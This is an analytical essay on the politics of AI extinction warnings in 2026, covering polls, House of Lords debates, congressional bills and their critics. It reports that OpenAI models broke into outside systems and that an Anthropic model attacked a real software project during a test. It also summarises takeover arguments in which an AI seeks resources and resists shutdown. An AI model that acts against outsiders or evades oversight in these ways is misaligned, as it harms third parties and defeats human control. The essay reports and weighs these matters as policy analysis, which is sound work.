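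Public concern was high by autumn 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September. Sixty-three per cent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, as did 60 per cent of Trump's 2024 voters. Asked to choose, 48 per cent wanted development to pause and 31 per cent wanted it to continue. About half thought AI leaders who warned of extinction were sincere, and 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. A CBS News poll the same month, *CBS News' Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

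*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. But few thought either party would handle it better, so voters who cared about AI had little reason to switch parties and no obvious way to turn their concern into political pressure.

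Unlike poll respondents, officials also have to choose a particular measure, defend its cost and justify it to the people it restricts. The results for Claude Mythos gave them what they needed to do this, and ministers acted without waiting for a public campaign. A p(doom) of 10 per cent is more frightening than a flaw in an operating system, but it gives a minister no basis for choosing a measure.

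A theme that persuades the public can also lead officials to a different policy from the one its advocates wanted. A legislator who hears from worried parents can respond with age checks on chatbots. That would be a reasonable response to what the parents asked for, but it would not change how frontier models are tested.

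## Why did lawmakers take up extinction warnings in 2026?

In October 2025, existential risk came last in a test of which messages about AI would move Americans to act. Eleven months later, researchers at one company wrote on social media that AI might kill everyone, a claim politicians had already heard many times with better arguments. Dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action.

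### A book argued from theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Developers make modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than writing it line by line, so they can't read off its goals. A system that performs well in training may not have the goals its developers intended. The book compares this with evolution, which gave people a taste for energy-rich food, yet people now buy artificial sweeteners with few or no calories. They argue that a machine far more capable than us, with goals that are even slightly wrong, would use the planet's resources in ways that leave no room for people. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how it would win, just as a novice playing a chess program can predict the result but not the program's moves. They want an international treaty to stop anyone from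 building such a machine.

Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, later held the book up at a hearing, recommended it and remarked that the title told it all. Most of his audience would have learned the book's conclusion without the argument for it. Sherman has also called engineered intelligence a more explosive issue than the spread of nuclear weapons, so he probably used the book to support a view he already held.

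### Two debates in the House of Lords

On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, asked the British government how it would keep advanced AI "safe and controllable" (Hansard, 2026). He based his question on a warning from Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, about "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He then quoted the 2023 statement on extinction, said that machines able to improve themselves might lead to a "superintelligence explosion", and recommended the film *Ex Machina*, in which an AI stops people from switching it off. None of the peers who spoke after Fairfax made fun of him, whereas ten years earlier an MP had apologised before mentioning *The Terminator*.

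Fairfax wanted the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban. Several peers agreed with most of this, and Baroness Cass thought his estimate of a five-year window was optimistic. Others raised different worries. Baroness Kidron talked about the state's dependence on American suppliers, and Baroness Bennett, who was sceptical about AGI, talked about power cuts. Baroness Foster raised both superintelligence and unregulated talking teddy bears. Baroness Harding argued that the AI Security Institute studies how models behave, and that somebody should decide how they ought to behave. She proposed an inquiry like Mary Warnock's into embryo research, which Bostrom's institute and its allies had also proposed in 2016.

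Lord Leong, speaking for the government, said MI5's warning was about responsibility, not "panic or science fiction scenarios". He told peers that some experts expected AGI by 2030, that the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models, and that up to £15 million would fund research on keeping advanced AI controllable. He granted none of Fairfax's three requests. He said most AI should be regulated at the point of use, and Lord Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether that gave developers of general-purpose models a free pass.

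McCallum, the head of MI5, made the argument much easier to raise because nobody could plausibly accuse him of promoting a product or belonging to an eccentric movement. He had also described loss of control as a security problem without mentioning extinction, and Fairfax added the warning about extinction himself.

Later that month Lord Hunt asked the government to seek an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. The blogger Lovkush collected the passages he found most substantial from the debate in *A pause on superintelligent AI?*. Lord Strasburger presented almost all of the theoretical argument, including that an AI could design better successors and could learn that resources and protection from shutdown help it reach its goals. But several peers who took the danger seriously doubted the remedy. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium impossible in the short term while Donald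 Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko called it unenforceable and wanted the government to consider legally requiring companies to give the AI Security Institute access to their models. In the passages Lovkush selected, the minister never mentioned superintelligence directly, although she said the institute was tracking abilities that could help AI evade human control.

### The incidents of July

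At a House roundtable in April 2026, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked experts whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Many members were also worried about Claude Mythos, according to the Associated Press account in Newsday. Republicans were already raising the question before that summer's incidents, though nobody had yet made it urgent.

OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its most advanced models had hacked into outside systems, including a major repository of computer code, and called the incident "unprecedented". Within days Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models it considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*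 (2026). Companies would also have to report incidents and build the technical means to suspend their models. Moran still supported AI development, saying in *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), an article on Lieu's website, that AI will keep advancing "and it should".

That month an Anthropic model also attacked a real software project during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute published its investigation in October and says that no harm resulted. Earlier research on misbehaving models had faced the objection that a staged scenario may reveal little about ordinary use. In these cases the systems under attack belonged to real people who had not agreed to take part, although the model in the British case was still working on a test. A break-in is far from a seizure of power, but the incidents showed that capable agents could act against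 outsiders without being told to, and a legislator could understand this without any theory of the models' goals.

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI research. The request was cautious, since a government could help develop these tools without committing to use them. In August, the chairman of the Congressional Progressive Caucus led a group of House Democrats in pressing AI executives about hacking, Common Dreams reported.

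### A resignation and a number

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and on 8 September posted his reasons on X. In the line that spread, he claimed that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He put the probability above 10 per cent within the next decade. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that extinction could come in the next few years.

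Neither the claim nor the number was new. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk had given similar figures, and that Dario Amodei had told Axios a year earlier that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". But Coxon's post got more than 110 million views within the week, and most of the people who saw it had never heard researchers talk this way. Axios suggests that they took the estimate as a safety alarm. Passengers would get off a plane if Boeing's head of safety gave them the same figure, but inside a laboratory, 10 per cent can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented.

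Hubinger also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. Listeners could discount his probability estimate as a guess, but he was well placed to know whether his employer had a plan.

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes how little their proposals had in common. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, wanted a special session of Congress. Senator Ruben Gallego suggested a bipartisan select committee, and Lieu again promoted his kill switch. Moran asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking".

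The following week the senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked for a vote on their existing bill for a federal programme to test advanced AI. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they argued that "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about whether agents could wreak havoc on cyber infrastructure. Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the hack of the code repository Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Senators could therefore hear from a famous scientist and learn about the evidence from the incident at the same briefing.

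### Why September, and not 2023?

In March 2023, reporters at the White House laughed when one of them read out the warning that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Hubinger's sentence makes a similar claim just as bluntly. Since the framing had hardly changed, something else must explain most of the difference in the response.

AI grew more capable between the two warnings, going from writing homework to finding flaws in operating systems. In the Lords debate, Viscount Camrose recalled that AGI was a thought experiment in his first university course on AI, in 1999. Axios wrote that frontier AI had made "breathtaking leaps" in a single year in autonomy, hacking and the ability to speed up AI research. These advances probably did more than anything else to make people listen, but they can't explain the timing, because the models available on 8 September were much the same as those available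 the week before.

The incidents came early enough to influence lawmakers, who cited them. The kill-switch bill appeared within days of OpenAI's disclosure and more than six weeks before Coxon's post. Hawley and Blumenthal also based their letter on hacking, although they sent it at the height of the panic over extinction. But the incidents alone had produced only a bill and some pressure on executives, not dozens of calls for emergency action. They also don't explain the Lords debates, which took place six months earlier.

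Solender dates the "frenzy" from Coxon's post, and the sequence of events supports him. Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic when he left, and Hubinger ran the team responsible for solving the problem. The heads of the leading laboratories had signed a warning in 2023 but kept building, so they could be accused of using doom as marketing. That accusation was harder to make against an insider who had given up his shares. The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria. Everyone Else Loses* complained that national news coverage left out how briefly Coxon had worked at Anthropic. The complaint was reasonable as a point about how much he could have learned there in four months, though Solender's report did mention that figure. It matters less for his main claim, about what his colleagues believed, because several of them confirmed it in public.

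The 1,100 employees who signed the July letter were also insiders, and there were far more of them. The main difference was that Coxon and Hubinger were blunter. "It could kill us all" is easier to repeat than a request for pacing tools, which needs explaining. To that extent framing did matter in September, but the blunter warning worked better, contrary to the usual advice that campaigners should avoid opening with extinction.

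The case that lobbying prompted lawmakers to take up extinction warnings is strongest in Britain. Fairfax thanked the campaign group ControlAI for help with his speech, and Baroness Ritchie cited its briefings. The group's adviser had briefed more than 70 lawmakers by May 2025. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) claims that the group's work led to both debates. It reports that about half of the British lawmakers the group briefed, more than 110 in all, went on to support its campaign, and that fewer than 15 staff produced these results. The figures are the group's own, and the report also appeals to donors, but the speeches support its main claim. Voter pressure and the incidents are less likely explanations here, because peers are unelected and the incidents had not happened yet.

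Canada offers a rough comparison. *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026) is by the man who runs ControlAI's campaign there. He briefed more than 135 members of the Canadian parliament, mostly alone, and over 40 parliamentarians now publicly support the group's statement. The statement became public in June 2026, before OpenAI's disclosure, so persistent briefing can win signatures without a crisis. However, politicians give up very little by signing, and those in Canada read the same AI news as everyone else.

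The link between lobbying and lawmakers' warnings is weaker in Washington. ControlAI had briefed more than 90 congressional offices by March, about a sixth of the total if each belonged to a different member. Other campaigners tried to reach the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for online creators, who had to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society. It also mentions a viral video about superhuman AI that Sanders made with Jeffrey Ladish, a safety researcher, months before Coxon resigned. Sanders had therefore taken up the issue before September, as had Lieu, Hawley and Blumenthal, who already had bills. Lobbying may have helped to prepare some of the people who spoke first, but nobody has shown that it persuaded the dozens who followed.

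One reason was the congressional elections due on 3 November, since regulating AI was popular. A Quinnipiac poll reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found that 91 per cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and that 74 per cent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. That distrust would lead people to discount a chief executive's warning and believe a researcher who had quit. Democrats could also blame Republicans for inaction. Joe Morelle, a Democratic congressman from New York, told Solender that Republicans "should be ashamed" of having done nothing. Many of his colleagues spoke of AI as a task for 2027, when they hoped to be in the majority.

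The election explains how lawmakers responded better than it explains why. With four days of House business left before the election, a member could demand action knowing that a vote on it was unlikely. Yet Luna and Hawley are Republicans, and they were asking a Congress controlled by their own party to act.

The evidence suggests that the two posts by Coxon and Hubinger triggered a reaction among people whom better models and real break-ins had already made uneasy. A few of those people had bills ready. The same posts would probably have had a worse reception in 2023, but no one can test that.

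### Members who were not persuaded

The top Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who arrive with "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility. This is the most direct testimony available on how an extinction claim affected an individual official, and the effect was negative. But the lawmaker agreed that Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a select committee, partly because it would save their own staff from having to learn the subject.

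The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, was harsher. He described the warnings as little more than fear of data centres and of change, wrapped up in well-crafted tweets, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. He thought competition and cooperation with the government would deal with the risks. Michael was not neutral, since his department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic and had already moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers.

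House Speaker Mike Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated, and that companies that wanted to slow down were free to do so. He argued that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that week. Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, rejected the idea that the danger was a hoax, but wanted the industry to take the lead in regulating itself. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) found Republicans who distrusted the largest AI companies but seemed to trust the technology, and who dismissed the warnings as a money grab.

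Leaders of both parties had shown little interest in earlier AI bills, according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). By late September, the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election was a fairly weak one about the electricity costs of AI, as News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reports. By contrast, officials had summoned the heads of the largest banks in April, on the day Anthropic announced what its Claude Mythos model could do. Although the extinction warnings got far more public attention than Mythos, the people with power to act gave them far less in the short run.

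### The president changes his tone

On 14 September Donald Trump wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax, and asked when anyone had ever seen the leaders of an industry call for regulation that could bankrupt it. The leaders' apparent disregard for self-interest had helped make the warnings believable in 2023, but Trump took it as a sign that something was wrong with the warnings. A warning whose credibility depends on the speaker can fail with a listener who distrusts that speaker. In another post Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

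Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported in October. Reuters quoted him in early November as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

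A task force is better evidence of concern than a speech because it requires staff. But Trump put an intelligence official in charge, and he continued to judge any restriction by how it would affect competition with China. Both choices fit the security framing that had kept American AI testing going in 2025. He could set up the task force without accepting that AI might cause extinction, and he has not said what, if anything, changed his mind.

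### Three proposals and one common element

By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer compared them that day in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much more they would require:

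| Proposal | Status or sponsor | Distinctive provisions |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan, Democrat | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties; power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

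The FRONTIER Act had changed since September. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had written a version that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years and required large developers to publish safety frameworks, much as California's law does. The suspension made it unpopular with some safety advocates and some Democrats. Trahan wanted the regulator in the Commerce Department so that the public could see its work, rather than "buried inside the national security apparatus".

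Coxon and Hubinger had warned about a future superintelligence that nobody knows how to control. Evaluations can examine only models that already exist. They help with this danger if harmful abilities develop gradually enough for testers to notice them in time, as the White House assumed in 2016. Requiring approval before release leaves another gap, because a company might lose control of a model that it uses only internally. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the warnings, because it would put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government slow development itself. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in early 2027, they would apply from the middle of 2028, with about two years left in the decade that Coxon was worried about.

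Taking the warnings at face value would mean banning superintelligence, as Sanders and Casar wanted, but none of the three measures does that. Legislators who heard that AI might kill everyone mostly responded with bills about testing, as the governments at Bletchley Park had done. Members who otherwise disagree can support testing, since even someone who thinks extinction absurd can vote to test whether a model can break into a power company. Hawley argued for his own testing bill on modest grounds, saying that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it".

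In September, California enacted a law that sets rules for independent auditors of AI products, and OpenAI's head of global affairs supported it. The law revives an idea from SB 1047, which was vetoed in 2024 and would have required yearly audits. SB 53 had dropped that requirement.

### Taking AI seriously without expecting extinction

Some critics accepted that AI was powerful and risky but thought lawmakers should not have listened to warnings of extinction. The psychologist Steven Pinker separates "AI safety", which he regards as a real concern, from "AI doom". *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) begins with *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which a superintelligence releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker quotes it at length, evidently believing that this is enough to discredit it. He also notes that Scott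 Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, has put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. Alexander had challenged him to a public debate with money at stake, but Pinker declined because he considers competitive debates a poor way to find the truth.

Pinker explained his doubts in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argued that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and doesn't come with a desire to dominate. In his view, evolution gave some animals that desire for reasons that don't apply to machines. He also argued that the scenarios contradict themselves, because they require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and a machine that can outwit everyone but misunderstands a simple instruction.

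Yudkowsky and Soares can accept much of this. The AI they describe has no urge to dominate, and it understands what people want. It takes control because control helps with almost any goal, and it disregards people's wishes because training gave it different goals. The events of 2026 bear most directly on Pinker's point about foolish engineers. OpenAI's agents got into other people's systems, so a leading company had deployed them without adequate checks. But engineers who make such a mistake and then correct it are also behaving as Pinker would expect, provided that the early mistakes are small enough to survive.

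Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan took a different position on 10 November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on its capabilities. A hospital or court can't reorganise as fast as a laboratory can train a model. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They recommend reforming institutions and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

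That chasm offers one way to reconcile the year's evidence. Breaking into a computer is a checkable task, since the intruder either gets in or doesn't, while running the world is about as open-ended as a task can be. A legislator who accepts the distinction could therefore take the July incidents very seriously, spend money on defences and still doubt Hubinger's 10 per cent. This position is weakened by the fact that slow-moving institutions delay the benefits of AI more reliably than the harm. OpenAI's agents, for example, could break into Hugging Face without the company first adopting them.

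Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, which Hubinger's side considers the most likely route to disaster, but they don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. The two sides can agree on nearly everything current models do and still disagree about whether it would, and none of the evaluations in the three proposals could settle that question before the relevant models exist.
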